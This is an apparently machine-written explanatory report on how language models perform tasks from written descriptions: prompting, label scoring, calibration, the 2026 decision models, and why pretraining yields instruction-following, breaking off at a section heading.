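# Natural-language task descriptions and zero-shot use of language models

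## What it means to specify a task in words

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Such a model can often perform a task that nobody trained it for if its input includes a written explanation of the task, such as "Translate this sentence into Polish", followed by the sentence. The explanation is called the task description, and the whole input is called the prompt. The method became widely known with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2019 and 2020. Earlier systems needed a large collection of solved examples for each task, which was much more expensive to produce than a written description. Today, anyone who types a request to a chatbot is writing a task description.

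### Models that continue text and models that fill in a blank

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by giving every possible next word a probability. In their example, "So long and thanks for" has a 44% chance of continuing with "all", 33% with "the" and 15% with "your". (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" is close enough for most purposes.) During pretraining, the model makes these predictions across a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to annotate the text, because it already contains the right answers.

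The GPT models predict each word using only the words to its left. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first of them on more than 7,000 unpublished books and described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). A GPT model can write by repeatedly predicting the next word, picking one, and adding it to the text.

BERT, which Google researchers presented the same year, fills in blanks. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, used largely the same method but trained for longer and on over 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. Blank-filling models are no good for writing paragraphs, but they can answer a question if the answer fits in the blank. A user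 can therefore describe a task to either kind of model, by ending a GPT prompt where the answer should begin or by leaving a gap for the answer in a BERT prompt.

### Learning a task from labelled examples

A labelled example is an input paired with its correct answer, such as a film review that a person has marked "positive". Supervised training changes a model's weights on many such pairs so that its answers match the labels. Researchers call this fine-tuning when it starts from a pretrained model. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by adding one small output layer, with an output for each label, and adjusting all the weights. They trained a separate copy of the model for each task. This took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised cloud processors, but the tasks in their main benchmark came with between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples each.

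Researchers commonly get those labels by recruiting people and explaining the task to them in writing. In *Learning from Task Descriptions*, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) point out that researchers discard the explanation once the annotators have labelled the data, on the assumption that the labels now capture everything in it. The model then trains only on inputs and labels. The assumption fails outright with two examples, and it is imperfect even with hundreds of thousands, because models also pick up accidental regularities in the labelled set.

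### Two restaurant reviews

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) gives an example with two labelled reviews. "This was the best pizza I've ever had" belongs to class A, and "You can get better sushi for half the price" belongs to class B. The task is to label a third review, "Pizza was average. Not worth the price."

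The examples don't determine which class the third review belongs to. Class A might be for reviews that praise the food, reviews that do not mention prices, or reviews of pizza. The pizza rule puts the third review in A, and the price rule puts it in B. The praise rule probably puts it in B too, though "average" is not strong criticism. The praise and price rules clearly give different answers for an invented review, "Superb ramen, and so cheap", which is A under the praise rule and B under the price rule. If the prompt also says that the task is to identify whether the text says anything about prices, both reviews are B, and every later review has an answer as well.

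Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this problem experimentally in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Each of their sentences had two features that could decide its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. People and models saw two labelled sentences, one from each class, and had to label a third. When the instruction did not name the relevant category, people generally scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The exception was negation, which people always identified as the relevant feature without help from the instruction. When the instruction named the category, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks.

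Models in 2022 varied in how well they used instructions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a large model with further training on human feedback, came close to the human scores once the instruction named the category. Models of similar size without that training did poorly on the same instruction, as did small models that had the training. A description can therefore contain all the information a task requires and still not help a particular model. Giving more examples could also make the task clear. In runs of up to twenty examples, the best model outperformed the human participants, though an ideal reasoner would have identified the task from fewer examples.

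Without a description, a model may still favour one interpretation of the examples over another. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports tests in which the examples in the prompt fitted two features equally well. GPT-3 models were strongly biased towards sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. An instruction could shift the bias, but a strong bias was sometimes hard to overcome. Given the two restaurant reviews, such a model might well have judged them by quality by default, and the sentence about prices would have had to override that.

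### The task as part of the input

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, put the general idea in the notation of probability. A system that has learned a single task estimates

p(output | input),

the probability of each possible output given the input. The task appears nowhere in the expression because it never varies. A general system has no such luxury. One user may submit the third restaurant review and ask whether it mentions prices, and another may submit the same review and ask whether the customer was delighted. The input is identical, and the right answer is "yes" for one user and "no" for the other. No single distribution over outputs can serve both, so a general system must model

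p(output | input, task).

Earlier researchers had often built the task into the network or its training, for instance by giving each task its own components or by using a training procedure that adapts the weights to each task. The GPT-2 paper uses a simpler option, which is to write the task as text. A translation example becomes one sequence containing the words "translate to french", then the English, then the French. A reading-comprehension example becomes "answer the question", then a document, a question and an answer. Because the task, input and output are all in one sequence, producing the output from the task and input is a case of predicting what comes next from the text so far, which a GPT model already does.

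Radford, Wu and colleagues credited this way of writing tasks to an earlier project at Salesforce Research. *The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) cast ten language tasks as question answering, including translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and working out what a pronoun refers to. Every example consisted of a question, a context and an answer, and the question specified the task, as in "What is the translation from English to German?" One network learned all ten tasks together, with no task-specific components. The translation question suits any English sentence, but some questions suit only one passage, such as "Who is the illustrator of Cycle of the Werewolf?" Weller and colleagues argue that a question that makes sense for only one input hardly counts as a task description.

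McCann and colleagues still trained on labelled data. Their ten training sets range from 80 examples for pronouns to 840,000 for extracting relations between things named in a text, and together hold almost 1.9 million. The question format then let the network classify the sentiment of Amazon and Yelp reviews with 82.1% and 80.8% accuracy, without training on either. Accuracy fell little when the experimenters replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry". The network was flexible, but it had already trained on the sentiment of film reviews, so only the source of the text and the names of the labels were new. For less similar tasks, translation into Czech and the recognition of names, McCann and colleagues fine-tuned the network. The GPT-2 team kept the idea of writing tasks as text but dropped the labelled training.

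### What "zero-shot" means

Researchers have used the term "zero-shot" loosely. In older work, as Weller and colleagues explain, a zero-shot system had to handle classes absent from its training data, while the task stayed the same. For example, a program that sorted news stories by topic might be given a story on a new topic. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) credits OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models, which match images with text, with shifting the goal from unseen classes to unseen tasks. Language research had already made that shift by 2019.

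The GPT-2 paper applies "zero-shot" to any use of the model "without any parameter or architecture modification". This rules out changing the model but allows examples in the prompt. Radford and colleagues put pairs of English and French sentences before a sentence to translate, and sample questions with answers before a factual question. Brown, Mann and colleagues called the term potentially ambiguous in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), because a model given such examples is "not truly learning from zero examples". They instead named their settings by the number of solved examples in the prompt. Zero-shot means an instruction alone, one-shot means an instruction and one example, and few-shot means as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100.

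This report uses "zero-shot" in the strict sense, meaning that the model gets no labelled examples of the task, either in the prompt or for training at the time of use. GPT-2's translations therefore count as few-shot. Schick and Schütze use "few-shot" for training on a small labelled set, which changes the model's weights, while Brown and colleagues use it for putting examples in the prompt, which does not.

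This definition is strict, but it concerns only what the user supplies. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, observe that zero-shot ability in language models emerges only with extremely large amounts of data. A large collection of web text may well include solved examples of the task in the prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (2026) still avoids the term "zero-shot" in favour of "any-task inference", partly because a model could memorise every possible task if the set of tasks is fixed and finite. In practice, the concern is contamination, the presence of test items, or of training examples for the tested task, in a model's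 training data.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. For a given class, precision is the share of items the system put in the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's items that the system found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

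An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Of 100 reviews, 10 mention prices, and a useless system answers "no" for every review. Its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is about 0.95 for the class "no" and 0 for the class "yes", which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.47. A second formula is also called macro-F1, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) reports that it can give overly high scores to systems that favor one class this heavily, and recommends averaging the class scores instead. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that researchers rarely state what they mean by "macro", so small differences between scores from separate papers call for some caution.

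Writing a sentence takes far less work than labelling 392,000 examples, so a task description would be useful even if it worked only moderately well. How useful it is depends on how a few words in a prompt steer a network that has only learned to predict text, how far that ability extends, and where supervised training on labelled examples does better.

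## How a description and an input become a prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to words, but a user who wants to sort restaurant reviews needs a label for each one. The simplest way to get a label from the probabilities is to turn the review into a sentence with a gap and see which words are probable there.

### Templates and label words

Schick and Schütze did this for Yelp reviews, where the task was to guess how many stars, from one to five, the customer had given. They used templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for the input and a blank for the answer. One template puts "All in all, it was ___." after the review. They chose a label word for each possible answer: "terrible" for one star, then "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". The template contains no instruction, but it still describes the task, because after a restaurant review almost any word that fits the blank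 will be a verdict. To sort news stories by topic, they put "Category: ___" before the story and used the label words "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech". Finding out whether a review mentions prices would only require another template, such as "Does the customer mention prices? ___", with "yes" and "no" as label words.

A blank-filling model such as RoBERTa reads the completed template and gives every word in its vocabulary a score for the gap. The user keeps the scores of the label words and ignores the rest. If x is the input, P(x) is the template with x in its slot, v(l) is the label word for label l, and M(w | P(x)) is the model's score for word w in the gap, then the score of a label is

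s(l | x) = M(v(l) | P(x)).

A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

q(l | x) = exp(s(l | x)) / Σ exp(s(l′ | x)),

where the sum runs over all the labels l′. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. The whole procedure is called label scoring, and it leaves the model's weights as they were.

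The division also discards the label words' total probability. Two label words with probabilities of 40% and 20% across the whole vocabulary give the same result as two with 0.4% and 0.2%, although in the second case the rest of the vocabulary has 99.4% of the probability.

### Answers longer than one word

A text-continuing model such as GPT-3 can score label words in the same way, provided that the template ends where the answer should begin. It can also score answers of any length. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrate this with a question from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. The prompt is "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The user runs the model once with each option attached and multiplies the probabilities of the option's tokens:

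P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to get low scores merely for being long. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score(y) = (1/n) × Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.05, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The product for the longer option is 0.03, so the shorter option has the higher raw probability. But the longer option has the higher average log probability per token, at −1.17 against −3.00.

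Neither rule is always better. Holtzman and colleagues tested both on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the right continuation of a passage, averaging per token raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2%. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%. The two rules give the same ranking when every option is a single token.

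### Letting the model write its answer

Chatbot users rarely see probabilities. The model writes an answer, and a program that needs the result searches the text for one of the labels. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, used this method to sort social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear. They counted an answer as valid only if it named exactly one of the four. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna broke this rule 9 times in 50,532 requests. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, broke it 6 times, but 178 times when the instructions were in English instead of Italian.

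Writing an answer and scoring the labels usually lead to the same choice. When Piccolo and colleagues applied label scoring to Qwen3.5-2B, its macro-F1 differed from that of its written answers by 0.1 points. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which the two methods agreed whenever the written answer was valid. It also cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow written instructions, wrote one answer while the probabilities of the first token favoured another. This can happen if the model would have started with "The answer is", because label scoring then reads the probabilities at a point where the model would not have written a label.

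Label scoring needs the model's probability for each label, which companies do not always provide. The interface to GPT-6 Luna gave Piccolo and colleagues only the probability of the chosen answer, so they could not score the alternatives. A model that writes out its answer can also reason first, which can make a large difference on harder questions.

### Asking whether the text entails the label

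An older method uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) credits it to a 2019 benchmark by Yin and colleagues. The model learns from sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. To classify a news story, the user pairs it with one hypothesis for each label, such as "This text is about sports" and "This text is about business", and picks the label whose hypothesis gets the highest entailment score. Sorting news is still a zero-shot task in the sense used here, because the model's labelled training data were for entailment. The hypothesis serves as the template, and the model must run once for each label.

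This was long a standard method, and a widely used zero-shot tool from the software company Hugging Face runs on such a model. Aarab compared 38 models on 22 English datasets and found that entailment models stopped improving as they grew larger. The best result, a macro-F1 of 0.72, came from Qwen3-Reranker-8B. Search engines use rerankers to measure how well a document matches a query, and Aarab supplied the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. Instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion weights reached 0.67. Qwen3-Reranker-8B is itself a label scorer because, as Tang and Zheng explain, it computes its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

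### Why the most probable label word can be wrong

Suppose a model receives a restaurant review followed by "All in all, it was" and gives "great" a probability of 0.020 and "terrible" a probability of 0.012. (The numbers in this example are invented.) "Great" has 62.5% of the two label words' combined probability, so label scoring classifies the review as positive.

The user then replaces the review with a neutral input, such as "N/A", and finds probabilities of 0.030 for "great" and 0.006 for "terrible". People write "all in all, it was great" more often than "all in all, it was terrible", so "great" has a much higher probability even without a review. Dividing each word's probability with the review by its neutral value gives 0.67 for "great" and 2.0 for "terrible". The review made "great" less likely and "terrible" more likely, so the prediction changes from "great" to "terrible". Scaling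 the two ratios to add up to 1 gives a 25% probability that the review is positive.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) measured GPT-3's bias toward common topic names on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries spread evenly over 14 topics. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a topic more often if the topic's name was more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

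Synonyms cause a different problem. Holtzman and colleagues give the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't among the options, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, because different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the first option is written as "U.S. of A."

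Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition can change a prediction. The remainder is 1 minus the total probability of all the options. If it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, the prediction is safe, because even giving the whole remainder to the runner-up would not change the winner. With 0.55 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 for "puddle", the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so the prediction is safe. The invented review falls far short of this condition. Its two label words hold 3.2% of the probability and are 0.8 percentage points apart, while the other 96.8% covers words such as "excellent" and "awful".

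### Dividing by a neutral context

The division in the example is a general method:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | neutral context).

The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information. Bayes' rule shows why it should help with synonyms as well as with common words. If P(y) is the neutral probability of the answer, then P(y | x) / P(y) equals P(x | y) / P(x), and P(x) is the same for every option. Ranking the options by the ratio therefore ranks them by how probable each one makes the question. "Whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" can both make a question about submerging oneself probable, and a high score for one doesn't lower the other's.

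Brown and colleagues used this correction for GPT-3 on three test sets: ARC, OpenBookQA, which also has school science questions, and RACE, which comes from English exams in China. Their neutral context was just "Answer:" or "A:". Holtzman and colleagues chose one to suit each task, usually the last words of the prompt, such as "because" for the question about the bar. These are some of their zero-shot results for the largest GPT-3 model, as percentages of correct answers:

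| Test set | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC, harder questions | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC, easier questions | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| RACE, middle school | 55.7 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| RACE, high school | 42.4 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

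The gain is very large on OpenBookQA and negligible on RACE. The division gave the best or joint best result on ten of the 16 test sets. It does badly where an answer's own probability is a useful clue, because it removes that information. For example, GPT-2 generated the wrong endings in HellaSwag, which often read strangely on their own, and many right answers to the easier ARC questions are stock phrases.

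It is less certain that surface form competition explains the gains. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions, using each option as a prompt and scoring the same continuation after both. For example, "it was crowded so" and "it was 3 AM so" were both followed by "the bar closed". This removed competition between strings, so the accuracy of raw scoring should have risen if competition had been holding it back. Accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. For the largest model, dividing by the neutral context gave 89.2% on the original questions, while the reversed questions gave 83.6%. The correction clearly helped on COPA, but perhaps mainly by removing the advantage of common phrases.

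The method worked less well for the GPT-3 team, improving results on only 5 of the 17 datasets they tried, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues. Using the all-purpose "A:" as the neutral context may be part of the reason. Listing the options in the prompt is a simpler way to deal with synonyms. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on three datasets with six models, and their tests were few-shot because the prompts also included solved examples. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Listing the options did not always raise accuracy, and it substantially lowered accuracy for two models trained only to predict text. For models that benefited from seeing the options, dividing by the neutral context generally made results worse. The correction is therefore most useful for base models (those without instruction tuning) when the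 prompt doesn't list the options.

### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues developed a close relative of this method for tasks with fixed labels. Their prompt for film reviews contained two solved examples and then an input, and they replaced the input with "N/A". An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

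corrected score(l) = p(l | x) / p(l | empty input).

A review that GPT-3 rated 60% positive would be classified as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and no text. They called the method contextual calibration, though "calibration" more often means agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right.

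Without examples in the prompt, the method raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, which has four news topics, and from 47.4% to 57.4% on TREC, which has six question types. But Holtzman and colleagues got 75.4% on AG News using the same model's raw probabilities and their own template, so much of the 30-point gain may have come from correcting problems caused by the original template or label words. Their raw score on TREC was 47.2%, close to the original 47.4%, so the improvement there seems more reliable.

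The correction's weakness is its assumption that an empty input favours no label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) shows how this assumption fails when the input has two parts. In a test of whether a sentence answers a question, the empty version is "Question: N/A, Answer: N/A". The two parts match perfectly, so the model favours "entailment", and the correction then penalises that label on every input.

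The problem persists in more recent models. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tried the method on five zero-shot systems. It lowered every system's macro-F1 on sentences from financial news and on posts that might contain hate speech, by between 7.6 and 27.0 points. On three other datasets it mostly made little difference. The method probably failed on financial news because the most common label there, "neutral", is also a sensible label for "N/A", so the correction penalises that label when a model correctly assigns it to "N/A".

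### Decision models

Since September 2026, several companies have offered decision models, which return a probability for each option in a closed list and generate no text. The developer sends a text, one or more questions about it, and the options for each question, with a short definition of each option if needed. These models are meant to replace general models for such choices. According to *Our Own Jev* (2026), a general model can use hundreds of tokens to choose among a handful of options, sometimes returns prose that the program cannot read, and writes a made-up confidence value as text instead of computing one.

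The first of these products was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026. Tang and Zheng give its price as 4.2 US cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture and says only that it is "neither small nor an LLM", so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses label scoring. OpenAI Decisions is a separate way of calling OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI has not documented how it works either.

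The open systems are easier to examine. Strands Decider 2B consists of a two-billion-weight base model from the Qwen3.5 family, an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and an output layer that produces one probability per option. It was trained partly to reproduce the outputs of a model twice its size. Nimble-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with an adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. Iqbal and colleagues ran it by labelling the options with letters and applying softmax to the letters' scores. This is Schick and Schütze's procedure with letters in place of label words. Tang and Zheng trace the whole product category back to Schick and Schütze's work and to the answer scoring in GPT-3. The main novelty is that developers can declare new options with every request and get probabilities that their software can use directly.

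Decision models are also sensitive to the choice of label words, as earlier models were. Tang and Zheng report a test in which experimenters swapped the option names "yes" and "no" but left the definitions in place. Jev's score fell from 0.815 to 0.581 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What the format adds and what the training adds

A decision model can differ from an ordinary language model in its training and in how it gives its answer. Comparing systems built on the same underlying model, or backbone, can separate the effects of these two differences.

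The format on its own has not improved accuracy. Piccolo and colleagues compared OpenAI Decisions with written answers from GPT-6 Luna, the model it was running on, across ten datasets in five languages. The two methods' average macro-F1 differed by 0.1 points. The median response time was 229 milliseconds for Decisions and 1,107 for written answers. Rastogi and Saravia (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, trained one small model with a range of output layers, and every version scored between 81.3% and 82.0%. A layer with half a million weights did as well as one with 27 million. *Our Own Jev* likewise found no measurable gain from training the output layer, although it tested this with a single training run.

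Tang and Zheng reached a similar conclusion after auditing 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, 21 made no comparison with label scoring on an ordinary language model, so they could not show whether the format had helped. The five that clearly made this comparison found no independent advantage in accuracy. In one of them, a purpose-built output layer and the model's ordinary word probabilities both reached 76.1%. The audit covers only the first nine days after Jev's release, but the later same-backbone comparisons agree with it.

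Training can help a good deal. Strands Decider 2B scored 9.7 points of macro-F1 above Qwen3.5-2B, a general-purpose model built on the same base. The gap was still 9.6 points when Piccolo and colleagues applied label scoring to Qwen3.5-2B, which gave it the same output format as Strands Decider. Strands Decider performed about as well as the four-billion-weight model that had helped to train it, so the training seems to have transferred that model's ability to one half its size.

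Training can also do harm. Iqbal and colleagues compared Nimble-9B with Qwen3.5-9B using identical prompts and numerical precision, so the adapter was the only difference. Nimble's probabilities were better calibrated on two datasets of requests to digital assistants, and its macro-F1 was 0.7 points higher on one of them. On financial news, it scored 12.0 points lower, mostly because of errors on neutral sentences. Nimble called 285 of the 565 neutral sentences positive, compared with 159 for Qwen3.5-9B. The people who labelled this dataset judged each sentence as an investor would, and Iqbal and colleagues suggest that Nimble's synthetic examples may reflect a different idea of good news. They couldn't test this explanation. The loss persisted in two other prompt formats and at higher numerical precision.

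Another of their comparisons shows that an effect of prompt format can easily be mistaken for an effect of training. Tev1-4B, an open decision model, beat its backbone, Qwen3.5-4B, by 10.0 points on the same financial sentences when both received prompts in the format on which Tev1-4B was trained. In two ordinary formats, the backbone's macro-F1 rose from 63.5 to 73.1 and 72.2, and Tev1-4B's advantage disappeared.

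The decision models' probabilities are no more reliable than those from ordinary label scoring on a good model. Researchers commonly measure this with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In the emotion study, the three decision models had errors between 0.088 and 0.098, while plain label scoring gave 0.104 with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.074 with Qwen3.5-4B. Jev's error varies widely with the task. Iqbal and colleagues measured 0.007 on one set of assistant requests and 0.279 on hate speech, where Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the posts but correct on only two-thirds of those.

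### Implicit priors

A bias towards certain labels also shows up in a model's average prediction. If a model gives 100 reviews an average probability of 70% for "positive", then about 70 of them should be positive, provided that its probabilities are calibrated. Iqbal and colleagues call this average the model's implicit prior:

π(l) = (1/n) × Σ p(l | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over n inputs. (They also apply a little smoothing to avoid zeros.) Computing it takes no labels, though checking it for bias requires at least a rough idea of how common each class really is.

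In the financial news, 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41.0%, and Nimble-9B's was 22.7%, which is consistent with its tendency to classify neutral sentences as good news. In the hate speech data, 30.9% of the posts were hate speech, but the implicit priors of Jev, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B for that class ranged from 44% to 58%. On TREC's question types, Jev's implicit prior was within 5.2 points of the true share for every class. Matching the true share on average does not prove that a model is accurate, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

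Iqbal and colleagues found that using the true class shares to correct this bias can make calibration worse. They simulated changes in how common each class was and applied a standard method that estimates the new shares from the model's predictions. The method needs a starting point that represents the old shares. Starting from the true shares raised Jev's calibration error on financial news from 0.107 to 0.172, whereas starting from the model's implicit prior lowered it to 0.089. The model's bias involves more than wrong estimates of how common each class is, so the true shares don't remove it, but the implicit prior at least lets the method separate a change in the data from the model's existing bias. Labelled examples helped far more. On the hate speech data, the implicit prior reduced Jev's error from 0.271 to 0.254, and a correction that also used labelled examples reduced it to 0.071.

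## Why predicting the next word produces responses to descriptions

GPT-2 could follow task descriptions even though nobody trained it to. Radford and colleagues attributed this ability to its training text, in which people often announce a task and then perform it. In one article, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A reader who sees "in French" expects a French word, and a model that uses this cue will predict "parfum" much better than one that ignores it. To predict such passages well, a model has to infer the task and carry it out. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to do this simply because doing so improves its predictions.

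### Tasks that web pages already demonstrate

GPT-2 learned to translate a little French, although its developers had filtered non-English pages out of its training set. The set, called WebText, consisted of about 8 million pages that Reddit users had linked to. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French left in it, about a five-hundredth of the French text that researchers commonly used to train translation systems without translated examples.

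Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for demonstrations of translation in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Only 0.34% of the passages contained a sentence together with its translation, but these yielded more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages. Many pairs had labels such as "French:", "FR:", "Français:" or "Traduction:", which are in effect task descriptions that people wrote for other people. Some of these labels also worked well as prompts. Replacing the languages' English names with their own names raised PaLM's zero-shot score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation. Most of the gain came from PaLM writing in the right language more often, 97.2% of the time instead of 69.1%.

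To find out whether the demonstrations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the translated pairs. They scored translations with BLEU, a 100-point scale based on the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation. For models with one billion weights, removing the pairs lowered scores by 7.4 points on zero-shot translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian. For models with eight billion, scores fell by about 2 to 3 points in several of the tests.

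*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a larger effect from removing all bilingual text, which lowered the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents with parallel translations, 10–17% of the bilingual material, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the text that switches between languages, 72% of the material, raised it to just 12.4. The models therefore needed examples of translation itself. Without the parallel documents, the model often failed even to write in the target language. When translating into German, it wrote in German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on all the data.

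A model may also need to keep seeing the demonstrations. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received parallel text only at the start of training lost its ability to translate once that text ran out. But a model that can already translate may not need demonstrations for every language. According to *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), further training on Xhosa text alone improved Xhosa translation by most of the amount that training on translated pairs did.

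### Why the two objectives share a minimum

Radford and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Suppose that a training sequence contains a request for a translation, the English and the French. Ordinary pretraining minimises the prediction error over the whole sequence:

L(all) = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), summed over every token sₜ.

Supervised training minimises the same quantity, but only over the tokens of the output:

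L(task) = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), summed over the output tokens.

Each term is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the possible next tokens. A model that matches them everywhere minimises both sums, so the global minimum of the first objective is also a global minimum of the second. The converse is false, because a model that predicts the French perfectly and the English badly minimises only the second.

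This proves that pretraining and supervised training do not conflict in principle. We can infer little from this about what a real model learns, because no real model reaches the minimum. Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy" and said the problem becomes whether training can reach the minimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct supervision. GPT-2's predictions of WebText could still have improved when they stopped training it.

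A model that falls short of the minimum pretraining loss must make errors somewhere, and the loss does little to discourage errors on the task in particular. If a page of 1,000 words contains one translated word, that word contributes one of the thousand terms in the page's loss. Even a model that reached the minimum would reproduce mistakes in its training text. If people often gave wrong translations after "in French", the model would give wrong translations at the same rate.

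### Prompting as inference about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a more detailed theory. They treat each document as the product of a hidden concept, such as the conventions of a short biography, which determines what tends to follow what. A model can't observe the concept, but it predicts better if it infers the concept from the text so far. A prompt then works by changing which concepts are plausible. With tasks in place of concepts, the probability of an answer is

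P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks that the text might be performing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has read a long article and could either continue it or summarise it. Without a cue, the probability that the next passage is a summary depends on a 5% chance that the task is to summarise:

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049.

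The 0.6 is the chance of producing an acceptable summary if the task is to summarise, and the 0.02 is the chance of producing one while continuing the article. The user now adds a cue such as "TL;DR:", which web users often put before a summary, and the probability of the summarising task rises to 90%:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.542.

The cue makes a summary 11 times as likely without making the model any better at summarising. Even a perfect cue could raise the probability only to 0.6, and raising it further would require a model that summarises better. The cue raised the odds of summarising from 1:19 to 9:1, so by Bayes' rule it must be 171 times as common before a summary as before a continuation. An ambiguous phrase such as "In short" would raise the odds less, because writers also use it in the middle of an article.

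### What the theory proves

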